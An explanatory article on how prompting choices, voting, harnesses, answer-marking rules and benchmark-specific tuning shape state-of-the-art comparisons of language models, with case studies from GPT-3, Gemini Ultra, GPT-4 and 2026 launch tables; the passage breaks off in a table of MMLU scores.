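# Few-shot prompting and benchmark-specific tuning in state-of-the-art comparisons of language models

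## What a state-of-the-art claim compares

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score published so far. A laboratory that releases a new model usually publishes a table comparing its scores with the earlier records, and the headline improvement is the difference between them. Academic papers make the same kind of claim. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers mentioning "state-of-the-art" in the abstract often exceeded 30% at major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025.

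Readers of a state-of-the-art claim may expect a better average score, a margin large enough to matter, wins on most of the tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the benchmark. Researchers usually check only the average, according to Oh, who tested the other expectations on ten public leaderboards and found that at least one of them failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models. That analysis takes each score as given. A more basic problem is that the two scores may come from different evaluation protocols. The protocol is everything besides the model that decides a score, and all of it can differ between two rows of a table: the examples and wording in the prompt, the reasoning and attempts allowed, the tools, and the way a program extracts and marks the answer.

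### Training, development and test sets

Many benchmarks have a training set, a development set, and a test set. Model builders may learn from the training set in any way they like. They use the development set to choose settings, such as how long to train or how many examples to put in a prompt, and keep the test set for the final score. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the basic split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

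Tuning on the test set can make a method appear better than an equally accurate rival. The University of Cambridge course handout *Dataset splitting* describes a researcher whose method scores 64% on 100 test questions, while a rival method scores 68%. A changed setting gives 62%, and the researcher keeps changing settings until, after eight experiments, one gives 77%. If both methods reliably get 40% of the questions right and do no better than a coin flip on the rest, and new settings change only which guesses are right, both have a true accuracy of 70%. A single run would reach 77% a little less than one time in twenty, but the best of eight runs would do so about one time in three. The handout therefore advises experimenting on the development set and, ideally, running the test only once.

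### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers that determine which words it predicts. Pretraining sets these numbers, starting from random values. A training program has the model predict missing pieces of ordinary text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more likely next time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes pretraining GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to predict each token from the ones before it.

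In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion weights that was trained to fill gaps in text. Given "President Franklin … born … January 1882", T5 had to supply "D. Roosevelt was" and "in". This training needs no hand-labelled text, and the model learns facts along with grammar because facts help it fill the gaps.

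Fine-tuning continues adjusting a pretrained model's weights on examples of one task. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to produce the answers to factual questions, and held back a tenth of the training questions to pick the best version of the model. The new weights are better suited to that kind of question. Fine-tuning requires labelled data, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task.

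### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, so it must contain everything the user wants to convey about the task. Suppose the task is to give the past tense of an English verb, and the test item is "sing".

| Setting | Everything the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Give the past tense. sing → |
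| One-shot | Give the past tense. walk → walked; sing → |
| Few-shot | Give the past tense. walk → walked; bring → brought; go → went; sing → |

In each case the model continues the text, ideally with "sang". The few-shot prompt above contains three solved examples, often called demonstrations, so it is a three-shot prompt.

The number of examples in a few-shot prompt varies. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for roughly 10 to 100 demonstrations on most tasks. Brown and colleagues drew them at random from the benchmark's training set and, where a separate development set existed, tried several numbers of examples on it before running the test. So even a prompted score can depend on some use of the benchmark's own data. "Few-shot" can also refer to fine-tuning. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the term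 for fine-tuning a smaller model's weights on 16 examples of each class, with an equally small development set because a larger one gave a significant advantage. A row marked "few-shot" may therefore belong to a model whose weights changed, although in reports on large language models the term usually means prompting.

Two further techniques raise scores without changing the model's weights. Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or examples to get the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, using examples that include the intermediate steps. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 16% to 47%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result and describes chain-of-thought prompting as standard. Majority voting, also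 called self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question and submits the most common one.

### The move from fine-tuned to prompted evaluation

Until about 2020, fine-tuned models had the highest scores on most language benchmarks. Brown and colleagues objected that fine-tuning needs a large labelled dataset for every new task, and that a big model trained on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score exaggerates how well it performs the underlying task. People usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples. Prompting offered a way for models to do something similar, but early results were poor. A 2019 attempt reached only 4% on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions.

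Brown and colleagues hypothesized that scale would close the gap between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. They ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings, with no weight updates, and reported the existing records, most of them from fine-tuned models, in the same tables. The results varied widely by task. On LAMBADA, where the model must guess the last word of a passage, few-shot GPT-3 scored 86.4% against a previous best of 68.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or set of instructions, it scored 79.3% against 85.6%. On the first round of ANLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 36.8% against 73.8%, barely better than guessing among three options.

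Brown and colleagues said they were comparing zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompting "not as competing alternatives, but as different problem settings", which trade benchmark performance against the amount of task data required. They were describing only these three prompted settings, but they place fine-tuning on the same spectrum, at the end that requires the most task data, and the same reasoning applies to it.

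A problem setting specifies what the solver has to work with, which varies from person to person. An insurer with eighty thousand sorted letters wants to know how well a model can sort letters after training on them, so the relevant score is a fine-tuned one. Someone with a new task and only an afternoon to spend on it wants to know what a model can do from an instruction and a handful of examples, so the relevant score is a few-shot one. Both scores are percentages on the same test, so readers may rank them when they appear in a single column. The ranking is informative if readers keep the settings in mind, but concluding that one model is better than another requires further argument.

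### GPT-3 on question answering

GPT-3 set a record on one factual question-answering dataset and was well behind on another. TriviaQA consists of questions from quiz-league websites. Natural Questions consists of search-engine queries, each paired with a Wikipedia article containing the answer. WebQuestions also comes from search queries. The usual scoring rule is exact match, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to an accepted one, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation.

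GPT-3 was compared with two types of fine-tuned model. The T5 models of Roberts and colleagues were closed-book, meaning that they answered from their weights alone. One of them had also received extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out, a technique called salient span masking. The other type was RAG, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which searches 21 million short Wikipedia passages for each question and writes an answer with the retrieved text in its input.

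| System | Weights | Task examples used | Documents | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 626 million | training set, by fine-tuning | yes | 68.0 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| T5 with extra pretraining | 11 billion | training set, by fine-tuning | no | 60.5 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| T5 | 11 billion | training set, by fine-tuning | no | 50.1 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3 zero-shot | 175 billion | none | no | 64.3 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
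| GPT-3 one-shot | 175 billion | 1, in the prompt | no | 68.0 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3 few-shot | 175 billion | 64, in the prompt | no | 71.2 | 29.9 | 41.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 outscored the best fine-tuned closed-book model with no examples in its prompt. One example brought it level with RAG, and 64 put it 3.2 points ahead. That is very few examples compared with the 78,786 training questions that Lewis and colleagues count for TriviaQA. This result is encouraging for anyone without labelled data for a task.

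The comparison shows much less about why GPT-3 scored higher. GPT-3 had about sixteen times as many weights as T5, and Brown and colleagues also tested smaller versions, which allow a rough check on how much size contributed. With 13 billion weights and the same 64 examples, GPT-3 scored 57.5, above plain T5 but below T5 with extra pretraining, so at roughly equal size it no longer beats the best closed-book rival. The 57.5 comes from development questions and the T5 scores from test questions, so a three-point difference in either direction is weak evidence. The extra pretraining alone raised T5's score by 10.4 points. The models' pretraining text also differed, and a bug in a filter left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's. Brown and colleagues judged the effect of this overlap minimal on most datasets.

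The 71.2 shows that a very large pretrained model given 64 examples can outscore much smaller models given tens of thousands. It doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning, because the table has only prompted scores for GPT-3 and only fine-tuned scores for T5. Separating the effect of the model from that of the method would require prompted and fine-tuned scores for both models. Brown and colleagues left the fine-tuning of GPT-3 to future work.

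### Why the loss on Natural Questions is hard to read

The order reverses on Natural Questions, where few-shot GPT-3 scored 29.9%, the best closed-book T5 36.6% and RAG 44.5%. RAG's lead over GPT-3 may come from its access to documents, rather than from GPT-3 storing less knowledge or being a worse model. Lewis and colleagues compare RAG with a T5 model of similar size, 770 million weights, which was also fine-tuned but had no documents to consult. It scored 28.9%, 15.6 points below RAG, while few-shot GPT-3 was 14.6 points below. The two gaps may have different causes, but access to Wikipedia alone could plausibly produce a gap as large as GPT-3's on a benchmark whose answers come from Wikipedia.

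Scores also depend on the form of the answer. GPT-3's weights were identical in all three of its rows, so its stored knowledge did not change. Yet its score doubled from zero-shot to few-shot on Natural Questions and nearly tripled on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in pretraining, and that the examples let it adapt. Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 T5 answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong, only 62% were really wrong. In 20 cases the answer was right but phrased differently, in another 20 the benchmark's list of accepted answers was incomplete, and 17 questions could not be answered without knowing the date or the article they referred to. Asked where the US launches space shuttles from, T5 named a Kennedy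 launch pad, but the only accepted answer was "florida". Correcting for such cases raised the score from the mid-thirties to 57.8. Fine-tuning on some 79,000 questions gives a model far more chances to learn the accepted form than 64 examples do.

A loss under these conditions does not settle which model is more capable in general. The same GPT-3 weights that trailed RAG on Natural Questions also translated, did arithmetic and unscrambled words without further training, whereas Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned RAG for each task. Whatever its source, RAG's 14.6-point lead is still a real advantage for somebody who needs factual questions answered from Wikipedia.

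Scores in the same comparison may also come from different questions. GPT-3's zero-shot and one-shot results on TriviaQA come from development questions, while the RAG and T5 results listed beside them come from the official Wikipedia test set. This seems not to have mattered for GPT-3, whose few-shot score was 71.2 on both. But RAG scored 68.0 on the Wikipedia test set and 56.8 on the questions that researchers in this area more commonly use, a gap that Lewis and colleagues attribute to the Wikipedia set being easier to answer from Wikipedia. T5 with extra pretraining scored 60.5 on the Wikipedia test set and 51.0 on its development questions.

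The reported scores of older systems can change after another paper has copied them. The GPT-3 paper lists a T5 model at 36.6 on Natural Questions and 44.7 on WebQuestions, but a later version of the T5 paper gives 34.8 and 40.8. GPT-3's 41.5 on WebQuestions is below that model's original score but slightly above the revised one. A newer T5 variant in the later version scored 42.8, which is still higher than GPT-3.

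### Prompted models side by side in 2026

Prompted evaluation is now common. The main table in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new pretrained model from the Russian technology company Yandex, contains no models fine-tuned for individual benchmarks. Yandex ran all six models on its own infrastructure, mostly with five demonstrations in the prompt. This avoids several problems with the GPT-3 table, where the competing models' scores came from other groups' papers.

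Scores from different years are still hard to compare. On TriviaQA the six models score between 71.4% and 89.8%, and the lowest, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, is close to GPT-3's 71.2% from 2020. But Yandex used five examples where Brown and colleagues used 64, and had another language model judge whether each answer was correct. Exact match, the older method, is also still in use. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) applies it to both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

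The setting can also determine whether a model appears in a comparison. In Yandex's main table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solves 38.1% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench when given one worked example that includes reasoning. Yandex left the model out of its zero-shot reasoning table, which also includes LiveCodeBench, because the model's zero-shot scores stayed close to zero in every setting Yandex tried.

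## Recovering the protocol behind each number

The first step in judging a state-of-the-art claim is to write down how each score in the comparison was produced. Headlines seldom include this information, so readers have to collect it from the table's labels and footnotes, the paper's appendix, any evaluation code, and the system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. Eight entries cover most of the ways the protocols behind two scores can differ.

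| Entry | What to write down | Where to look first | What stays open if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and date, and whether the public can use it | Footnotes, system card | Whether users get the model that earned the score |
| Examples | How many, and from which set | Cell label such as "5-shot", appendix | Whether the prompt taught the model the answer format |
| Reasoning | None, written out, or an effort setting | Cell label such as "CoT", footnotes | How much the model could work out before answering |
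| Attempts | One answer, a vote, or the best of several | Cell label such as "Maj1@32" or "pass@1" | Whether one model had more tries than the other |
| Tools | Search, code execution, agent harness | Row label, footnotes, system card | How much of the work other software did |
| Tuning data | Any benchmark data behind the weights, prompt or settings | Appendix | Whether the gain is specific to this benchmark |
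| Answer marking | How a program extracts and marks the answer | Evaluation code, appendix | Whether a right answer in other words counts |
| Origin | Rerun by the publisher, or copied, and from where | Footnotes such as "reported" or "via API" | Whether the two scores share any of the entries above |

"CoT" means chain of thought, "Maj1@32" means a majority vote over 32 answers, and "pass@1" means a single attempt. An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps.

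The benchmark's name needs checking too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to the testing company Artificial Analysis, which used MATH-500, a smaller selection of those problems.

When an entry is missing, readers cannot credit the whole difference to the model, though the score may still be right and the developer may not have hidden anything. *Gemini* (2023), the report by Google's Gemini team on its first models of that name, gives an example where the entry is present. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, it reports 62.4% for Gemini Ultra and 56.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. Gemini Ultra's score, labeled "Maj1@32", came from a majority vote over 32 answers, and GPT-4V's came from a single answer. With one answer each, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, which reduced its lead from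 5.6 points to 2.6 and left it ahead in four of the six disciplines instead of five. Voting therefore produced more than half of the lead, which readers could not have known without the label.

A missing detail about how a model was tested matters more the more it could change the score. Differences in the number of attempts can easily explain a lead of two or three points but are unlikely to explain a lead of thirty. Differences in the harness can explain a lead that large. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's interactive puzzles with a standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. If the missing details could produce a difference as large as the headline improvement, the comparison does not show which model is better, and finding out requires a rerun under known conditions.

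### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 on MMLU

Google introduced Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, in December 2023. Its headline result was a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The previous record was 86.4%, held by OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra was also the first model to pass 89.8%, the level that MMLU's creators give for human experts. On its product page, Google labelled the GPT-4 score "5-shot" and "reported", and added a footnote that "evaluations of previous SOTA models use different prompting techniques". The technical report describes the technique behind the 90.0%, so readers can recover most of the protocol.

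| Entry | Gemini Ultra, 90.0% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, not yet on release | "GPT-4", with no date |
| Examples | No number in the label | Five |
| Reasoning | Written out, with a direct answer as fallback | None in the label |
| Attempts | 32, plus the direct answer | One |
| Tuning data | MMLU's validation split, to set a threshold | None in the label |
| Origin | Google's own run | Copied from OpenAI |

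The Gemini team called its method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. It works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in one of the answer options.
2. A program counts the answers and finds the most common one.
3. If the share of chains that agree on this answer is above a threshold, the program submits it.
4. Otherwise the program ignores the chains and submits the greedy answer, which is the option the model considers most likely when it answers without reasoning.

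Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains end in B, 75% agree and the program submits B. If 14 end in B and the rest are split between C and D, only 44% agree, so the program submits the greedy answer. The team thought that written reasoning may lower accuracy on questions where a model's chains contradict each other.

The 60% is invented for illustration. The team fitted the real threshold separately for each model, choosing the value that worked best on MMLU's validation split. A threshold of zero would turn the method into plain majority voting, and one above 100% would turn it into greedy answering, so a fitted threshold can never do worse than either on the validation questions. This is a mild form of benchmark-specific tuning, because a single number leaves little room for fitting the quirks of particular questions.

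The team ran GPT-4 through the same steps, so the report contains enough scores to compare the models under four protocols.

| | Five-shot | Greedy, no reasoning | 32 chains, plain vote | 32 chains, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 84.2% | about 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Ahead | GPT-4 by 2.7 | GPT-4 by 0.2 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

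The five-shot GPT-4 score comes from OpenAI, and Google measured the others. Google gives no exact GPT-4 figure for plain voting, but writes that GPT-4's whole gain comes from the 32 chains of thought alone.

GPT-4 leads in three columns and Gemini Ultra in one. The headline comparison used Gemini Ultra's score from the last column and GPT-4's from the first, which gave Gemini Ultra a 3.6-point lead. With the same protocol for both models, Gemini Ultra leads by 2.7 points in the last column and GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first.

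Routing raised Gemini Ultra's score from 85.0% with plain voting to 90.0%. It gives a different answer from plain voting only on questions where the chains disagree, so the whole gain came from those questions. On them, greedy answering beat voting by a margin equal to 5% of the whole test. On the questions where the chains agreed, voting beat greedy answering by 6% of the whole test. These effects nearly cancel, so plain voting scored only one point above greedy answering. Written reasoning therefore led Gemini Ultra to wrong answers on many questions it could answer directly, and the threshold was a way to detect them. For GPT-4, falling back to greedy answers added almost nothing.

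The 90.0% is a reasonable figure to defend, because Gemini Ultra wins in the routed column, where each model gets 32 chains and its own fitted threshold. Someone willing to pay for 32 chains per question would have been better off with Gemini Ultra. But Google adopted this method after finding that Gemini Ultra scored highest with it, and had no reason to look as hard for a method that suited GPT-4.

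Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, reports GPT-4 scores on MMLU in *Steering at the Frontier*. It used Medprompt, a prompting method it had developed for medical exam questions. GPT-4 scored 89.1% when the method combined five model calls and 89.56% with 20. An extended version, Medprompt+, mixed in simpler prompts and reached 90.10%, which beat Gemini Ultra's record by 0.06 points, or about eight questions on a test of some 14,000. The work took "just a couple of days". The new record was no better evidence about the models than the old one, because it compared a heavily prompted GPT-4 with a score copied from Google, and there was no Medprompt+ score for Gemini Ultra.

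Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra was behind GPT-4 on MMLU at five-shot. He also quoted a commentator who called the MMLU result "a bit fake / unfair terms" but considered the scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a real improvement. That was a natural conclusion, because both HumanEval scores were labelled "0-shot", with 74.4% for Gemini Ultra and 67.0% for GPT-4. But the GPT-4 score was copied, and when Microsoft ran GPT-4 on HumanEval, also zero-shot, it scored 87.8%. Scores with the same label can still differ in model version, prompt wording and marking.

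### Why published tables mix protocols

Copying a rival model's published score is free, while rerunning the model takes money and some skill in prompting it. Google states on its product page that it calculated GPT-4 scores itself "where reported numbers were missing", so it copied scores by default. Copied scores can also be attributed to the wrong model version. Microsoft's chart credits the five-shot 86.4% to GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, although OpenAI had published the same figure for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft took its GPT-4 score on HellaSwag from Google, which had taken it from an earlier report.

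Convention explains the MMLU headline better than cost does, because developers measure a new model against the published record, which was still GPT-4's 86.4%. The cost of rerunning GPT-4 does not explain it, because Google had already rerun the model with routing and printed the result, 87.29%, in the same table as the 86.4%.

Sometimes a rerun is impossible. Yandex could test every rival in its 2026 table because it had their weights, but Microsoft could not test Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet released. Few outsiders could have repeated Microsoft's result either, since Medprompt+ used confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet supply. Safeguards now cause similar gaps. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on three biology and chemistry benchmarks, because the two models refuse most of the questions. For two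 other benchmarks, the page lists under the name Fable the scores of Mythos, a variant with fewer safeguards.

Even with access to a competitor's model, a developer is likely to get more out of its own. Google ran GPT-4 on the MATH problems with four examples in the prompt and reported 52.9%, just below Gemini Ultra's 53.2%. Microsoft reported 68.4% for GPT-4 with no examples. On BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Google measured 83.1% for GPT-4 and Microsoft measured 89.0%. Part of the difference may come from the version of GPT-4, which Google did not specify. Both of Google's measurements were reruns, so an entry of "rerun" in the record does not guarantee that the score shows the rival model's best performance.

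Conventions also differ between models. In the MMLU row of Google's table, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Inflection-2 and Grok 1 have five-shot scores, Claude 2 has a five-shot score with written reasoning, and Gemini Ultra has a score based on 32 chains of reasoning. The row for GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, is more mixed. The Gemini team writes that it compares its 94.4% with a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique", but the label beside GPT-4's 92.0% is "SFT & 5-shot CoT", where SFT normally stands for supervised fine-tuning, and Gemini Ultra's label describes a vote over 32 answers. Where the text and the cell label disagree, the label is the more specific evidence.

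A change in convention can alter what counts as the state of the art. The Gemini report claims new records on all nine image benchmarks, but its table lists higher scores from earlier models on two of them. On VQAv2, which consists of questions about photographs, an earlier model scored 86.1% and Gemini Ultra scored 77.8%. On AI2D, which uses science diagrams, the scores were 81.4% for the earlier model and 79.5% for Gemini Ultra. Both earlier models were fine-tuned on the task. The Gemini team shaded such scores grey and acknowledged in the caption that comparing them with zero-shot scores was "not apples-to-apples", so the claim of nine records holds only among models without fine-tuning.

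The last reason is commercial. With a five-shot score of 83.7%, Google could not have announced a record or a win over human experts. But motive is hard to prove from published tables, and the evidence here is mixed. For MMMU, Google's product page shows the single-attempt 59.4%, although the vote had produced a higher score of 62.4%. The incentive is strongest where nobody else checks. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one organization had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 52% of the 181 cases where they could compare several organizations. That threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

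### Reporting standards of 2025 and 2026

Several groups have tried to make recording the protocol a normal part of publishing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities in model reports. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a short template in which each benchmark has one column for the zero-shot score and another for alternative prompting. A developer who filled in both columns could not present a heavily prompted score alone. The template would still put a five-shot score and a routed vote over 32 chains in the same column, so each score would need a label identifying its prompting method.

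Governments have published guidance as well. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is meant for developers, outside testers and companies that deploy AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always mark every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also hold prompts constant depends on what they want to learn. Evaluators who adjust their protocol between runs should record what they changed, why, and how the scores moved. In the Gemini case, this would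 mean publishing the thresholds that the team tried as well as the one it kept.

These documents have limited scope. The NAAIMES guidance is written for third-party evaluators rather than the companies that publish launch tables. It also refers readers to other documents for agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task. Agentic tasks make up much of a launch table in 2026.

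Current practice falls well short of the standards. Reuel and colleagues checked each result for the most basic settings needed to repeat it: the maximum output length, the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), and, for agentic tasks, the harness and the limits on the run. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. Among the 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers 0.0%. The researchers collected most of the data automatically from leaderboards and evaluation software, so they may have missed settings that a developer describes only in an appendix. But the check is lenient, because a result can pass without any record of how many examples were in the prompt.

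Smaller audits that checked model reports against a list of criteria reached similar conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers reported many details inconsistently, and all three reports omitted a few. The reports came out before the standard, so the comparison reflects earlier reporting habits rather than compliance. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covers 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and gives a point for each of five disclosures about multilingual testing. Two of the five concern contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Models with downloadable weights averaged 2.47 points and closed models 0.75. No closed model's developer reported contamination results.

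Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a week in early September 2026. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complained that the companies' launch tables gave coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling, and that Meta's model would be the best of these models by the published figures.

OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra has 17 footnotes, so it is a good test of how much of the protocol a reader can recover from a relatively well-documented launch. In the footnotes, OpenAI identifies which version of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol it tested, gives the wording of an extra instruction that Astra received on one coding benchmark, and names the model that graded the answers to a medical one. OpenAI also reran the Claude models on the medical benchmark. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus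 5 instead, so Fable's reported score is partly based on Opus 5's answers.

The scores in the table are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that OpenAI ran the model at several reasoning settings and kept the best result. The table does not give the setting, number of examples or number of attempts behind each score. On BenchCAD, an engineering design benchmark, Astra has 95.9% and Fable 5.1 has 84.3%. According to a footnote, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card. The footnote does not state whether Astra took the modified test.

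Astra's headline improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities is sevenfold, from 5.5% to 39.0%. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Sol's score is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that.

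## Checking the examples and layout of the prompt

The label "5-shot" in a results table doesn't specify which examples the tester chose, their order, the separators between them, the wording of the instruction, or how a program scored the model's output. On some models, changing any one of these can move a score by more than a typical headline improvement, so two scores with the same label may not be comparable.

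### What solved examples do for a model

A language model continues a text, and a bare question has many reasonable continuations, including another question. Solved examples rule out most of them by showing the form of the answer, such as one word or one letter, and which answers the scoring program will accept. They can also convey the task itself, which matters most when the labels mean nothing on their own. In one test in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models sort bank customers' messages into categories whose names had been replaced with codes such as "class_00". A model could learn what each code meant only from the examples.

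On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, the examples mainly convey the form of the answer. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a model also gives some probability to equally valid longer endings. GPT-3's developers recast the task as fill-in-the-blank, with several solved examples such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The same weights scored 76.2% zero-shot on the plain passages and 86.4% with the examples and the new layout. More than half of the 18.4-point improvement over the previous record of 68.0% therefore depended on how the developers posed the question. With a single example, however, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, below its zero-shot score, perhaps because a model needs several examples to recognize the pattern. For the smallest version of GPT-3, the few-shot layout lowered the score by almost 20 points compared with zero-shot.

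Stronger models seem to need examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for advanced models, examples with written reasoning mainly align the output format, and that zero-shot prompts scored highest in most settings. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples raised the direct-answer score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 16.6 points on one subjective classification task but lowered it on a test that involved sorting questions by type. Gains for larger models were generally smaller.

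Few-shot examples can also greatly lower a model's score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on tasks from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning problems, using the benchmark's own few-shot prompts. When asked whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue, the model scored 53.9%. It answered "yes" almost every time, although that was correct for only about half of the clauses. With the same task description and no examples, it scored 92.9%. Two Claude models scored 96.1% and 96.8% with the few-shot prompt, so they lead GPT-5.4 by more than 42 points if it gets the same prompt, but by only three or four if its zero-shot score is used. The paper promotes its authors' own rules engine, which scored 97.4%, so they had little to gain from showing that GPT-5.4 could recover, which makes the recovery more believable. However, they tried the simpler prompt on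 only one of the five tasks where GPT-5.4 had this problem.

### How a program marks a multiple-choice answer

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which look easy to mark. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post from a company that hosts AI models, uses a question from MMLU that asks, in slightly different words:

How does glucose get into a muscle cell?
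A. Through GLUT4 transporters.
B. Only when insulin is present.
C. With the help of hexokinase.
D. Through monocarboxylic acid transporters.

The correct answer is A. Suppose the prompt ends in "Answer:" and a model gives "The" a 40% chance of coming next, "A" 25%, "B" 15%, "C" 6% and "D" 4%. These figures and those in the table below are invented for illustration.

| Scoring method | What the program does | Result |
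|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | Compares only A, B, C and D, and picks the likeliest | A, right |
| Generated letter | Takes the likeliest next word of all | "The", wrong |
| Full-answer probability, summed | Adds up the log probabilities of every token in each option: −10.0 for A (10 tokens), −8.4 for B (7 tokens) | B, wrong |
| Full-answer probability, averaged | Divides each sum by the number of tokens: −1.0 for A, −1.2 for B | A, right |
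| Parsed text, first character | Lets the model write "The cell uses GLUT4, so the answer is A" and looks for a letter at the start | No answer, wrong |
| Parsed text, search | Looks for the words "answer is" in the same sentence | A, right |

Text is likelier when its log probability is closer to zero. Summing log probabilities favours short options because every extra token lowers the total, and averaging corrects for this. The model has the same knowledge in all six rows but answers correctly in only three. Letter probability is the most lenient method for a weak model because the program ignores every answer that is not a letter. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models do not always provide.

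A single results table can mix methods of scoring answers. On most multiple-choice tasks, GPT-3's developers compared the options by their average probability per token. On three benchmarks, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability without the question, because this gave higher scores on the development set.

The last two rows of the table describe a real failure, reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026). Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. Their program accepted an answer only if the text or its last line began with the right letter. Average accuracy was 14.2%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. When they searched the same stored answers for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 75.5%. Someone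 who saw only the first figure might have concluded that step-by-step reasoning makes small models much less accurate.

### Three programs for one benchmark

Hugging Face ran into these differences on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Users noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs, all with five examples in the prompt. The original program from MMLU's creators compares letter probabilities. HELM, from Stanford, checks the letter that the model generates. The Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared full-answer probabilities at the time. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the Harness left out the opening line that names the subject.

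| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
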